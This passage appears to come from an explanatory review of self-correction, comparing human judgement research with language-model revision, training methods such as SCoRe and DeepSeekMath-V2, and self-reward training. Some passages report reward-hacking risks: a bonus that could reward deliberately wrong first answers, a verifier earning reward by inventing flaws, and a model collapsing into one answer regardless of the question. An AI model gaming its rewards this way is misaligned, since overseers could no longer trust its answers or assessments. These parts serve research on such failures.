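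White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the same data and found no advantage for the special instructions. Herzog and Hertwig had used each person's median improvement across questions. If someone repeats three of five estimates and improves the other two, that median is zero. Students without special instructions repeated their first estimate 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students with them, and more than half of the students without them had a median improvement of zero. When White and Antonakis instead compared each person's median error before and after averaging, it fell by an average of 5.1 years in both groups, from about 131.

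Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, accepted that the advantage depends on the measure. But they defended their own measure, arguing that people really are reluctant to change an estimate and that the instructions are meant to overcome this. Their argument is reasonable, but a dependable benefit should show up under both measures. The data support averaging two guesses more clearly than they support assuming the first is wrong.

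The closest equivalent for models is self-consistency, which improved accuracy in the tests described earlier. The parallel holds well because the same statistics apply whether a person or a model makes the guesses. A model doesn't need to wait between attempts, since each one can start from the question alone. But as with people, combining attempts can't remove an error that most of them share, and Jin and colleagues' models mostly repeated their mistakes when they started again.

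### Starting a new conversation

A critique-and-revise loop usually keeps the first attempt in view. A developer can instead give the work to the same model in a new conversation, without the discussion that led to it. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether this helps a model find mistakes. (This is a different Song from the one who studied the generation-verification gap.) Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces in Korean, including programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each, such as a date calculator that counted Saturdays as business days.

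The model reviewed the work under four conditions. The table shows the share of its reported problems that matched a planted error, the share of planted errors it found, and the F1 score, which combines the two.

| Review | Reports that matched | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same conversation, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
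| New conversation, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A review in a new conversation was clearly better than a second review in the old one, but not reliably better than a single review there. It scored 11.5 points higher than the single review in the first run and 3.6 points lower in the second. Song left out the third run of the single review because the records might not have been the model's unedited output. Including that run would have made the new conversation's advantage statistically significant.

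The model also wrote its reviews in English in the new conversations and in Korean in the old ones, while the scoring program compared them with Korean descriptions of the errors. This difference in language could have favoured either side. The same model planted the errors deliberately, so the test provides little evidence about mistakes that come from a misconception, which the model would still have in a new conversation.

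Khullar and colleagues' results, described earlier, are stronger evidence for starting a new conversation, because their models were better at telling working code from faulty code when they reviewed it in one. Together, the two studies give developers good reason to move a second review to a new conversation. That review may still miss most of the errors, since nearly three-quarters went undetected even in the best condition of Song's experiment.

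### Arguing the other side

People tend to overlook evidence against what they already think, and telling them to be objective may not help much. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports experiments on how people judge new evidence about social issues and test their impressions of someone's personality. Getting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Similarly, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that experts who saw a suggested value before making an estimate were less influenced by it when they listed arguments against it.

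Both studies measured bias, but reducing bias usually improves judgement only if people were giving the other side too little weight, and models often give it too much. In another part of their experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that a second model had chosen the other latitude, and how accurate that model was. The second model didn't exist, so the researchers could set both its answer and its accuracy.

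Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in its answer and the adviser, which is right 70% of the time, disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Gemma's answer is right becomes

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%.

Gemma should therefore keep its answer unless its initial confidence was below 70%. But when its first answer was hidden, it usually switched unless its initial confidence was above about 96%. Even when the adviser was right only half the time, no better than a coin toss, it usually switched if its confidence was below 77%. On average, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule justifies, while agreeing advice changed it by about the right amount.

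An adviser's answer is external feedback, even if the adviser is made up, but models can also give too much weight to self-criticism. In *Who Flips?*, models changed their answers more often when an opposing argument appeared to be their own. In Zhang's tests, forceful instructions to switch answers did more harm than a neutral request to double-check.

The advice to consider the opposite therefore doesn't carry over well to models, at least as an instruction to doubt the first answer, because it was designed to correct a tendency that many models don't seem to have in this situation. A closer match to Herzog and Hertwig's method would have the model argue against its answer, produce a second one, and then combine the two. The result wouldn't depend on the criticism alone, although numerical estimates are easier to combine than essays.

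### Hiding who did the work

People may also judge their own reasoning more critically if they think it is someone else's. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) gave people five short logic problems, each with five possible answers, and asked them to explain their choices. Participants then saw the problems again, along with another person's answer and explanation for each. For one problem, the researchers secretly presented participants' own answer and explanation as someone else's, and told them they had given a different answer.

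About half of the participants later said they had noticed the trick, and the researchers excluded them. Of the rest, 56% rejected their own argument in the first experiment and 58% did in a second. They rejected arguments for wrong answers more often than arguments for right ones (66% versus 41% in the first experiment, and 69% versus 43% in the second).

People were much less selective about which answers they changed when they took an ordinary second look. In the second experiment, participants first gave quick answers and could then change them while writing their explanations. They changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

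In the first experiment, the share of right answers on the swapped problem rose from 41% to about 63% among participants who hadn't noticed the swap. This rise exaggerates the benefit of the disguise, because the researchers attributed the right answer to every participant whose real answer was wrong. If all of these participants had kept the answer attributed to them, 59% would have been right without judging any arguments. The difference between 66% and 41% is better evidence that people could tell their good arguments from their bad ones.

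The exclusions also limit the result. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that the remaining participants may not have been paying much attention to the problems or their own answers. In the first experiment, people who had answered correctly were more likely to notice the swap (64% compared with 41%), so the result may not apply to people who reason more carefully.

Kumaran and colleagues ran a close equivalent with Gemma. Averaged over all the kinds of advice, the model changed 13.1% of its answers when it could see them and 32.5% when it could not. When it could see its answer and got no advice, it never switched. The difference disappeared when the researchers told the model that the first answer had come from another model of similar size. It then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview also kept their answers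 more often when they could see them.

In an easy task where Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced its right answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of the answers it had actually given, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw. Both averages include cases with misleading advice.

This closely matches how people behaved in Trouche and colleagues' experiment, since both people and models were more likely to abandon an answer that seemed to be someone else's. It is weaker evidence that disguising authorship makes a model more accurate. Kumaran and colleagues did find that hiding the answer had one clear benefit, which was removing unearned confidence. Seeing its own answer, with no new information, raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points. When the answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence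 barely changed on average.

Labelling a model's draft as another model's may not affect how it judges whether an edit follows a clear rule. In a pilot by Guey and Bougault, two models accepted 44.3% of good edits to drafts labelled as their own and 43.5% of good edits to the same drafts labelled as another model's. The pilot used only 11 drafts, but the result agrees with their larger test, which found no sign that models defended their own work.

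### Having the right standard

More thought can also make people's choices worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences for brands of strawberry jam with expert ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. A second study made the same kind of comparison for 243 students' preferences for college courses. Wilson and Schooler argue that analysing reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use to choose. They also argue that rating every feature of every option can make people less able to tell good options from bad ones.

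Experts may not be the right judges of which jam a student should like, and disagreeing with them isn't a mistake in the way that a wrong exam answer is. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that a preference formed after reflection could be better informed. They think reflection can do harm because they assume that people often choose well without it. That may be true of jam, which people can taste, but it is less likely to be true of things they know little about.

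Poor criteria still help explain the other results. A student who substitutes a solution back into an equation can tell whether it is right. But someone asked to explain why one jam is better may judge by whatever is easiest to put into words, such as its thickness. Reviewing an answer against a written list of reasons helps only if they are the right reasons.

Results for models follow a similar pattern. In Stav and colleagues' tests, revision helped most on logic puzzles, where models could check each condition in turn. It made answers worse on film recommendation and sarcasm tasks, where a critique can easily sound sensible but misjudge what people would like or find insincere.

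Song's own paper is a small example of how much the choice of standard can matter. A new session reviewed the draft and found 15 errors, including figures in the summary that didn't match the results. Another session, which focused on the references, then found wrong author names in seven of the 15 entries. The first session was just as new to the draft but hadn't flagged the names. If the second session looked the names up, though, it was using external feedback.

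### Where the comparison breaks down

Between two attempts, people forget some of what they were thinking, and they may also sleep, read or talk to someone. Waiting doesn't change a model, because its parameters stay the same. If a developer leaves a conversation open for a week and then asks for a review, the second attempt can differ from the first only because the text in the model's context has changed or because sampling makes different random choices.

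Song therefore calls it a category error to equate starting a new conversation with taking a break. That follows from how models work, but the experiment doesn't test it. Song cites the failure of the second review in the same conversation as support, but that review came without a delay, so it can't show what a delay would have done.

Researchers can also easily remove a model's first answer completely, which they can't do with a person. Kumaran and colleagues measured Gemma's confidence when it had no memory of its choice. Trouche and colleagues had to disguise people's answers and rely on them not recognising what they had written a few minutes earlier, but about half said they noticed.

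People and models may behave alike for different reasons. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that both stick to earlier choices because of a basic strategy of staying consistent, but a model might do so because it learned from text in which people usually stand by what they have just said. Their experiments rule out simple copying and make it unlikely that the model just gives more weight to anything in its prompt than to what it learned in training, but they don't show why it treats its own answer differently.

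A small DeepSeek model in the study answered the latitude questions about as well as the other models but didn't follow the adviser.

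## Can training teach a model to correct itself?

A model that revises its answers without external feedback may have learned to do so from external feedback during training, such as rewards for revised answers that match an answer key. The methods below show that models can learn to correct themselves, but they all rely on correct answers or human grades somewhere in training.

### Learning to revise

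Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the first clear success, using a method called SCoRe, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers.

The researchers first tried two fine-tuning methods. In the first, they sampled pairs of attempts, kept those that went from wrong to right, and trained the model on them. Revision then lowered accuracy from 55.4% to 41.2%, a larger drop than before training, perhaps because no example showed a model leaving a right answer alone. When they added pairs in which both answers were right, revision raised accuracy by 0.4 points. In the second method, they matched wrong answers with right answers to the same problem, and revision raised accuracy by 1.8 points. When they added pairs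 of right answers to that data too, revision no longer fixed or spoiled any answers.

Kumar and colleagues give two reasons for these failures. The first is that the examples contain the original model's mistakes, but training changes which mistakes the model makes. One fine-tuned model got better at fixing the original model's answers while getting worse at fixing its own. The second is collapse, in which the model learns to write a good first answer and then repeat it almost unchanged.

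Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model is trained on its own latest attempts, but it doesn't prevent collapse. When the researchers rewarded correct second answers, accuracy on both attempts rose together and the model rarely changed its answer. On the training problems, giving the correct answer at first and repeating it earns the same reward as correcting a mistake.

SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer, and penalizes the model if its first answers drift from what the original model would write. The model can't do well by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to write a better second one. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) to the reward for the second, where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the rewards if α is 2, without the penalties for drift.

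| First answer | Second answer | First reward | Second reward with bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

As written, the bonus makes the reward for fixing a mistake larger than the reward for being right twice, so training could teach a model to give a wrong first answer and then correct it. That doesn't seem to have happened, since accuracy on first answers was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

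After training, revision raised accuracy on MATH from 60.0% to 64.4%. It corrected 29 of the 500 answers and made 7 correct ones wrong. In one problem, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first multiplied the numbers to get 192 and incorrectly gave the remainder as 1. In its revision, it replaced the 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7, and correctly got 3.

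The paper's headline improvement of 15.6 points is the difference between this gain of 4.4 points and the original model's loss of 11.2. SCoRe achieved 14.4 of those 15.6 points by teaching the model to change fewer right answers to wrong ones. The corruption rate fell from 30% to about 2%, while the correction rate rose only from about 10% to 14.5%. Together, these changes raised the break-even accuracy from 24% to 86%.

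Revision helped more on programming problems. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of problems and tested it on HumanEval, without showing it any test results. Revision raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%, a net gain of 20 programs out of 164. Before this training, revision had raised the model's accuracy by 3 points.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers is a stronger baseline than the original model. It reached 61.8% on MATH in one attempt, so SCoRe's second answer scored only 2.6 points higher, with twice as many attempts. But revision also helped when computation was equal. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote alone raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while making half of those solutions revisions raised it by 10.5. The researchers trained only one round of revision, so further rounds may not help as much.

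### Checking within a single answer

Reasoning models usually check their work before they give an answer, and training can encourage this even if the model is never asked to revise an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how this happened in a model called R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded attempts whose final answer matched the known one, or whose code passed tests if the task was to write code. It also rewarded attempts that used the required format.

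Each attempt's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 attempts had the right format and four had the right answer, those four would each score about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training then makes everything in the four successful attempts more likely, including any checking. Checking earns no reward of its own, so it should become more common only if it tends to accompany right answers.

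R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning became much longer. The researchers also noticed a sudden increase in its use of the word "wait", which they called an "aha moment". In their example, the model interrupts its work on an equation with "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts again with the same step as before, squaring both sides.

Reinforcement learning probably doesn't create this habit, at least in most models. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 18 models trained in a similar way from base models that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet 17 of the 18 still hardly used the word. One of those 17 improved from 10.8% to 91.4% but wrote "wait" only four times in almost 2.4 million tokens.

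The word "wait" usually came from training data. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers released intermediate versions, the word became common during a stage that included examples of reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised its frequency from 4.9 to 12.4 per thousand tokens. In another model, which the researchers had fine-tuned to write "wait", reinforcement learning removed the word completely while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. These counts don't measure how often a model checks its work, since it can do so without using any particular word.

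### Do "wait" moments lead to better answers?

The word "wait" is some evidence of an error. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions with and without a planted arithmetic mistake. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences of the mistake 74% of the time, up from 47%. It also wrote "wait" after 25% of the correct solutions, up from 20%. If one solution in ten contained a mistake, only about a quarter of the trained model's "waits" would follow one.

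Models are often less accurate when they change course during a solution. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, used GPT-4o to look for such changes in more than a million solutions, mostly from small models, and found them in about 6%. On mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was right in 14% of solutions with a change of course and 33% of those without one.

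Much of that gap comes from differences between the problems. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports that models use more words such as "wait" and "hmm" on harder questions. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared solutions to the same problem, the gap shrank from 18 points to about 8. Even the remaining gap doesn't prove that changing course does harm, because the solution may already have been going wrong.

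Experiments that intervene in the reasoning give better evidence. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro ran the small Qwen model again with an added instruction to wait and reconsider, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 23% of its wrong answers but also changed 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, reconsidering raises accuracy only if the model starts below about 51%, so the model gained because most of its first answers were wrong. The same instruction added less than half a point on cryptic crosswords. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), two models also did better on olympiad-style problems after researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of their reasoning.

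Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, prevented two small reasoning models from writing "wait", "hmm" and similar words. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, improved from 63.7% to 66.0% on a set of varied reasoning tasks but fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K. The smaller one fell by 3 percentage points on GSM8K. Both models could still check their work without using those words.

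These results are hard to interpret, partly because the list of banned words included "I", "we" and "using". The experiment also limited each response to 4,096 tokens, so a ban that shortened the reasoning could have helped a model finish within the limit. Without the ban, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 21.6% on AIME 2024, but it scored 53.0% in another study described below.

A check that a model writes may also have no effect on its answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly altered the numbers in a reasoning step and measured how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. They tested each step with the earlier steps intact and with errors in them, because a check might matter only when an earlier step is wrong. On MATH, more than 30% of the steps written by Kimi K2.6, a large model, had almost no effect in either condition. Most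 of these steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one example, a model wrote a correct check but then gave a wrong answer based on altered numbers from before the check.

Models can also write "wait" while doing different things. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes uses before and after a jump in the probability of the answer. Before the jump, the model is still working out the problem; afterward, it is usually double-checking. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) suggests that models with these habits are also less likely to get stuck repeating themselves on complex problems. The word seems to matter much less than whether the model does useful work after it.

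*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for words, and tracked each model's candidate answers and evidence. Depending on the model, 8% to 60% of the better interpretations it found didn't carry over into its later reasoning. When models noticed a conflict between an answer and the evidence, they failed to revise effectively in 33% to 67% of cases.

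All eleven models still did better on their final answers than on their first ones, by between 0.6 and 11.4 points. Qwen 3.8 Max rose from 50.0% to 58.4%, fixing 23% of its wrong answers and changing 6% of its right ones to wrong. This doesn't prove that the "aha" moments caused the gains, and the record of the reasoning may be incomplete. For example, GPT-5.5's visible reasoning averaged only 154 characters per puzzle.

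Guo and colleagues also tested whether earlier reasoning makes it harder for a model to correct itself. They stopped two models after each had noticed a conflict with a wrong answer, then had them continue with or without their previous reasoning. Both versions included the puzzle and a summary of the conflict. Without the earlier reasoning, Qwen 3.7 Plus kept its wrong answer 25% of the time instead of 57%, but it corrected only 11 out of 60 answers, up from 6. Qwen 3.8 Max also kept far fewer wrong answers, but its corrections rose only from 5 to 7 out of 44. Removing the earlier reasoning also led to more errors where the model had started with the right answer. Dropping a wrong answer is evidently easier than finding the right one, and in these puzzles the model may have misread the picture. Adding written facts about the pictures raised accuracy by 10 to 16 points in the three models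 tested.

### Rewarding honest self-assessment

Training on final answers doesn't suit proofs, which may have no final answer to compare and can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to judge proofs and then to judge its own. The model they started with tended to rate its proofs as correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

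To train the verifier, mathematical experts graded a sample of proofs. A complete, rigorous proof received 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions received 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one received 0. The verifier listed any problems and gave its own grade, and its reward was higher the closer that grade was to the experts'. But it could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade and citing problems that didn't exist. So experts also graded the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used those grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the grade. Including its score in the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as judged by the meta-verifier itself.

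The proof-writing model then had to follow each proof with an assessment of it. If both parts have the required format, the reward is

R = 0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × self-assessment score.

The self-assessment score is high when the model's grade is close to the verifier's and its analysis is sound. A model that writes a worthless proof can receive a reward of 0.24 if it grades the proof accurately, but receives nothing if it grades it as perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. The reward therefore favors honest assessment, but the model receives more if it fixes the problems it finds before finishing.

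As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. The researchers had the verifier analyse each proof many times and the meta-verifier check the problems it reported. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human grading entirely, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. The process still depended on a verifier and meta-verifier that had learned from human grades.

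The final model both wrote and judged proofs, so it needed no outside feedback when solving a problem. Expert graders found that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a university competition, it scored 118 out of 120. For each problem, the model started by writing 64 proofs and analyzing each one 64 times, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The competition scores therefore reflect a large search as well as good self-assessment. In a simpler test, the model repeatedly revised one proof at a time, and the average grade rose with more rounds. However, those grades came from the researchers' own verifier.

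### Practising recovery from mistakes

Tsui suggests that models overlook their own errors because they were trained mostly on polished answers. If so, training on mistakes and their corrections should help. Two methods from 2026 train models this way to correct mistakes partway through a solution, before giving an answer.

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) first trains a model to prefer a correct next step to an incorrect one. It then gives the model a solution containing a wrong step and trains it to prefer a continuation that points out and corrects the error over one that continues without correcting it. Across seven models and four sets of problems, the full method raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 5.2 points.

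Much of the gain came from learning to choose better steps, since the full method beat step-preference training alone by only 0.1 to 2.3 points. The gains were generally smaller for newer models, and the researchers suggest this is because those models already corrected themselves more often. All seven models also practised on mistakes from the same existing dataset, so many of the errors were presumably not ones they would have made themselves. Kumar and colleagues warned about this mismatch.

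In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Pi and colleagues (2026) trained models to recover from their own failed solutions. They had each model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems eight times each, cut the failed solutions in half, and had the model complete each first half five times. They kept the completions that reached the right answer and trained the model only on those, leaving out the first halves so that it wouldn't learn to repeat the original mistakes. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 30.0% to 37.5% on AIME 2025. The same amount of training on ordinary correct solutions raised it to 34.7%.

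The extra 2.8 points are less than one problem on a 30-question competition, although the researchers averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. The method also beat ordinary training on the other six benchmarks, for both model sizes. Some of the first halves may not have contained a mistake yet, in which case the model was practising finishing a hard problem rather than recovering from an error. Chen and colleagues call the method self-supervised because the model writes all the text it learns from, but a program uses the answer key to select which recoveries to keep.

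## What happens when a model is trained on its own verdicts?

The training methods in the last section used an answer key or human grades to decide what to reinforce. Self-reward uses the model's own verdicts instead. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sorts these rewards into three kinds: the model's own grades, agreement among its samples, and its confidence.

Training a model on its own grades can work for questions with no single right answer. For example, a model asked to explain to a child why the sky is blue writes several explanations and grades each one. Training then makes explanations like the highly graded ones more likely. Yuan, Pang and colleagues used this approach in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024).

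Majority voting suits questions with short answers, such as the remainder when 1,024 is divided by 7. Every attempt that gives the most common answer is rewarded. Since this method needs no labels, a model can train on the same questions it has to answer. Zuo and colleagues proposed this in 2025 as test-time reinforcement learning.

Confidence rewards depend on the probabilities a model gives to its tokens. If a model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, it gets a higher reward if it puts nearly all its probability on that answer than if "Sydney" is a close second. But a model that put the same high probability on "Sydney" would get the same reward for that answer. INTUITOR, a 2025 method, rewards this kind of certainty across a whole solution.

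### When most of the samples are wrong

Suppose seven of ten attempts at Terry's yogurt problem give $37.50 and three give the right answer, $75. A majority reward gives 1 to each wrong solution and 0 to each right one. When these rewards are scored relative to the group's average, as in R1-Zero's training, the wrong solutions get +0.65 and the right ones −1.53. An answer key would give the same numbers with the signs reversed. Training on the majority reward therefore makes the error more common, and the next vote is likely to favor $37.50 by a wider margin.

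*Co-RL* (2026), a paper on training several models together, proves that when a question has two possible answers, rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts strengthens whichever answer it already gives more than half the time. Chance also affects the vote. With nine attempts, a model that is right 60% of the time still gets a wrong majority 27% of the time. More attempts reduce that risk, but if the model is right only 40% of the time, they make a wrong majority more likely. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the dividing line between these cases at 50% for two answers. With more possible answers, the right one can win with a smaller share if the wrong attempts are spread over several answers.

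*The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes repeated training on the same answers as a race between the leading answers. Chance affects which one wins, and the winner tends to be settled early.

### Early gains, then collapse

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested majority reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and every solution that matched the majority answer earned a reward of 1. The study ran this separately on three sets of problems, compared it with training on the true answers, and measured accuracy on competition problems from outside the training sets.

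At its best, self-reward roughly doubled the model's accuracy. On two of the training sets, MATH and older AIME problems, it essentially matched the peak accuracy of training on true answers. On the harder DAPO set of about 17,000 competition problems, it reached about 75% of the accuracy that true answers produced.

The DAPO model's accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply while its reward suddenly rose. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. The same thing happened on MATH when training continued for more than two passes through the problems.

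The reward made this collapse possible because it is based on agreement, whether or not the answer is right. A model that answers "1" to every question always agrees with itself and earns the maximum reward. It also can't recover through further training, because when all 32 solutions get the same reward, each reward equals the group's average and produces no update to the model.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

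- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. Holding back 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, was enough to find a good stopping point.
- They had the original model vote on every problem once and kept those votes as fixed labels. Training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy. The model could no longer earn more by changing what the majority was.
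- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. This prevented collapse over three passes, even when they chose the problems by how strongly the model's samples agreed, which requires no labels.

The model did not collapse when the researchers trained it directly on small test sets. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it soon gave the same answer nearly every time it attempted a given problem, so training had nothing left to reinforce. Accuracy stayed high, but the gain over an ordinary majority vote was limited.

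### Why confident mistakes earn too much

Tan and colleagues trace the instability to the link between a model's reward and its confidence. They measure the problem in three ways.

Reward noise is the average absolute difference between the reward an answer gets and the reward an answer key would have given it. In the example with Terry's yogurts, all ten rewards are wrong, so the noise is 1. If the model had been less sure, with four samples at $37.50, three at the correct $75 and three at other wrong amounts, the last three would correctly get no reward and the noise would be 0.7. A more confident mistake therefore produces more wrong rewards. When the most common answer is right, majority vote has no noise.

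The self-feedback bias rate measures how closely the reward follows the model's own samples. It is 1 when the reward is exactly what the model would have given itself, as with an ordinary majority vote, and lower when something else influences the reward. A high rate helps when the majority answer is right and hurts when that answer is wrong.

The symmetry bias rate shows whether reward errors mostly give wrong answers too much reward or right answers too little. Suppose the model also answers an easier question and gets it right nine times out of ten. The majority answer to that question is right, so every reward is correct. Across both questions, 12 of the 20 answers are right, so evenly spread errors would affect three right answers for every two wrong ones, a ratio of 1.5. The actual errors gave too little reward to three right answers and too much to seven wrong ones, a ratio of 0.43.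 Subtracting the first ratio from the second gives a rate of about −1.1, and a negative rate means that the errors disproportionately favor wrong answers.

To separate these effects, Tan and colleagues added noise to correct rewards while training a small model on arithmetic. More noise slowed learning and eventually made training collapse. With the amount of noise held constant, rewarding wrong answers too much did more harm than rewarding right answers too little, because it pushes the model in another direction instead of only weakening the push towards the right answer.

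A method called RLER has two models vote together. Suppose one model gives a wrong answer in five of eight attempts and the right one in three, while the other gives the same wrong answer twice and the right one six times. Training the first model on its own votes would reward its mistake, but the pooled vote is nine to seven for the right answer. Each model therefore gets some external feedback from the other, although neither has access to an answer key. RLER also gives minority answers partial credit when the vote is close, trains on fewer samples from majorities with lower confidence, and merges the two models into one at the end.

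The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on DAPO, as percentages averaged over six sets of mathematics problems.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | Right at least once in eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Model's own grades | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Share of samples that agree | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Confidence (INTUITOR) | 33.7 | 48.3 |
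| Co-rewarding (a more stable agreement method) | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Answer key | 38.9 | 55.5 |

Tan and colleagues report that RLER beat Co-rewarding, the best self-reward baseline, by 6.2% and came within 3.6% of training on verified answers. These are relative differences, equal to 2.2 and 1.4 percentage points.

Training a small mathematics model on its own grades nearly halved its accuracy. This result doesn't show that self-grading fails in general, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that can solve problems can also grade them.

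Rewarding each answer by the share of samples that agree with it did worse than rewarding only the majority answer. If seven of ten samples agree on a wrong answer, each gets a reward of 0.7 instead of 1, which reduces the damage. But if those seven are right, they also get only 0.7, and the wrong answers get some reward. RLER mixes the two rewards to try to get the advantages of both.

### The case for self-reward

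Labels are scarce. A company may have plenty of unlabelled documents but few people who can mark answers about them, and for some problems nobody knows the answer. Rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer requires no labels, and it adds almost no computation because reinforcement learning already draws many samples per question. If the majority answer is usually right, as it often is in mathematics, most of the rewards will be correct.

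Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the reward can also help on questions where the majority is wrong. Training combines many questions into one update, and a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. In the first batch for one Qwen model, 76 questions had a wrong majority. The update still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of them, because of what the model learned from the other questions.

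Training a model on its own verdicts works when its mistakes are unrelated. The combined push from 100 wrong labels is only about ten times as strong as the push from one if their directions are unrelated, but 100 times as strong if they all push in the same direction. The right labels share a direction, so in a large batch they outweigh scattered mistakes.

Wilson and colleagues tested how wrong labels affect training by corrupting true labels and comparing the resulting update with the correct one. They measured the match with a cosine, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Reversing 20% of the labels at random left the cosine at about 1. Reversing the same share by length, with the longest right answers marked wrong and the shortest wrong answers marked right, cut it to 0.29. Rewards from real majority votes, 7.5% of which were wrong, gave 0.997.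 INTUITOR, which rewards a model's confidence, gave 0.90, or 0.97 after an adjustment for length, though even the adjusted version fell below 0.8 on two Llama models. A confidence reward favours the same kind of response on every question, so its errors cancel out less fully.

This helps explain why majority reward can work well at first and then collapse. Giving the same answer to every question is a mistake shared across all the questions. Shafayat and colleagues also used batches of only 16 problems, while Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared signal begins to dominate at around 40 to 50 problems per step in their main model. The smaller batches may have made collapse more likely, though nobody has tested this directly.

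Wilson and colleagues followed their model for only 20 steps, far fewer than the other model took to collapse. Even in that time, the reward became less reliable, with the model agreeing with itself more than its accuracy justified. The share of answers that earned a reward exceeded the share that were right by 9 percentage points at the start and by 15 at the end. With true labels, the gap stayed at 9 or 10 points.

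The two studies reached different conclusions about fixed labels. Shafayat and colleagues found that using votes from the original model made training more stable without much loss of accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found that these votes were nearly as accurate as the current model's but produced far less of the correct update, and they recommend using the current model's labels. Developers may therefore have to choose between helping the model learn faster and avoiding collapse.

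### Does the model learn anything new?

Majority reward might only make the model give its most common answer more often. If so, training should raise the accuracy of single answers but leave the majority vote unchanged. Wilson and colleagues tested this on 500 MATH problems not used in training.

| Reward | Gain for a single answer | Gain for a vote among 64 answers |
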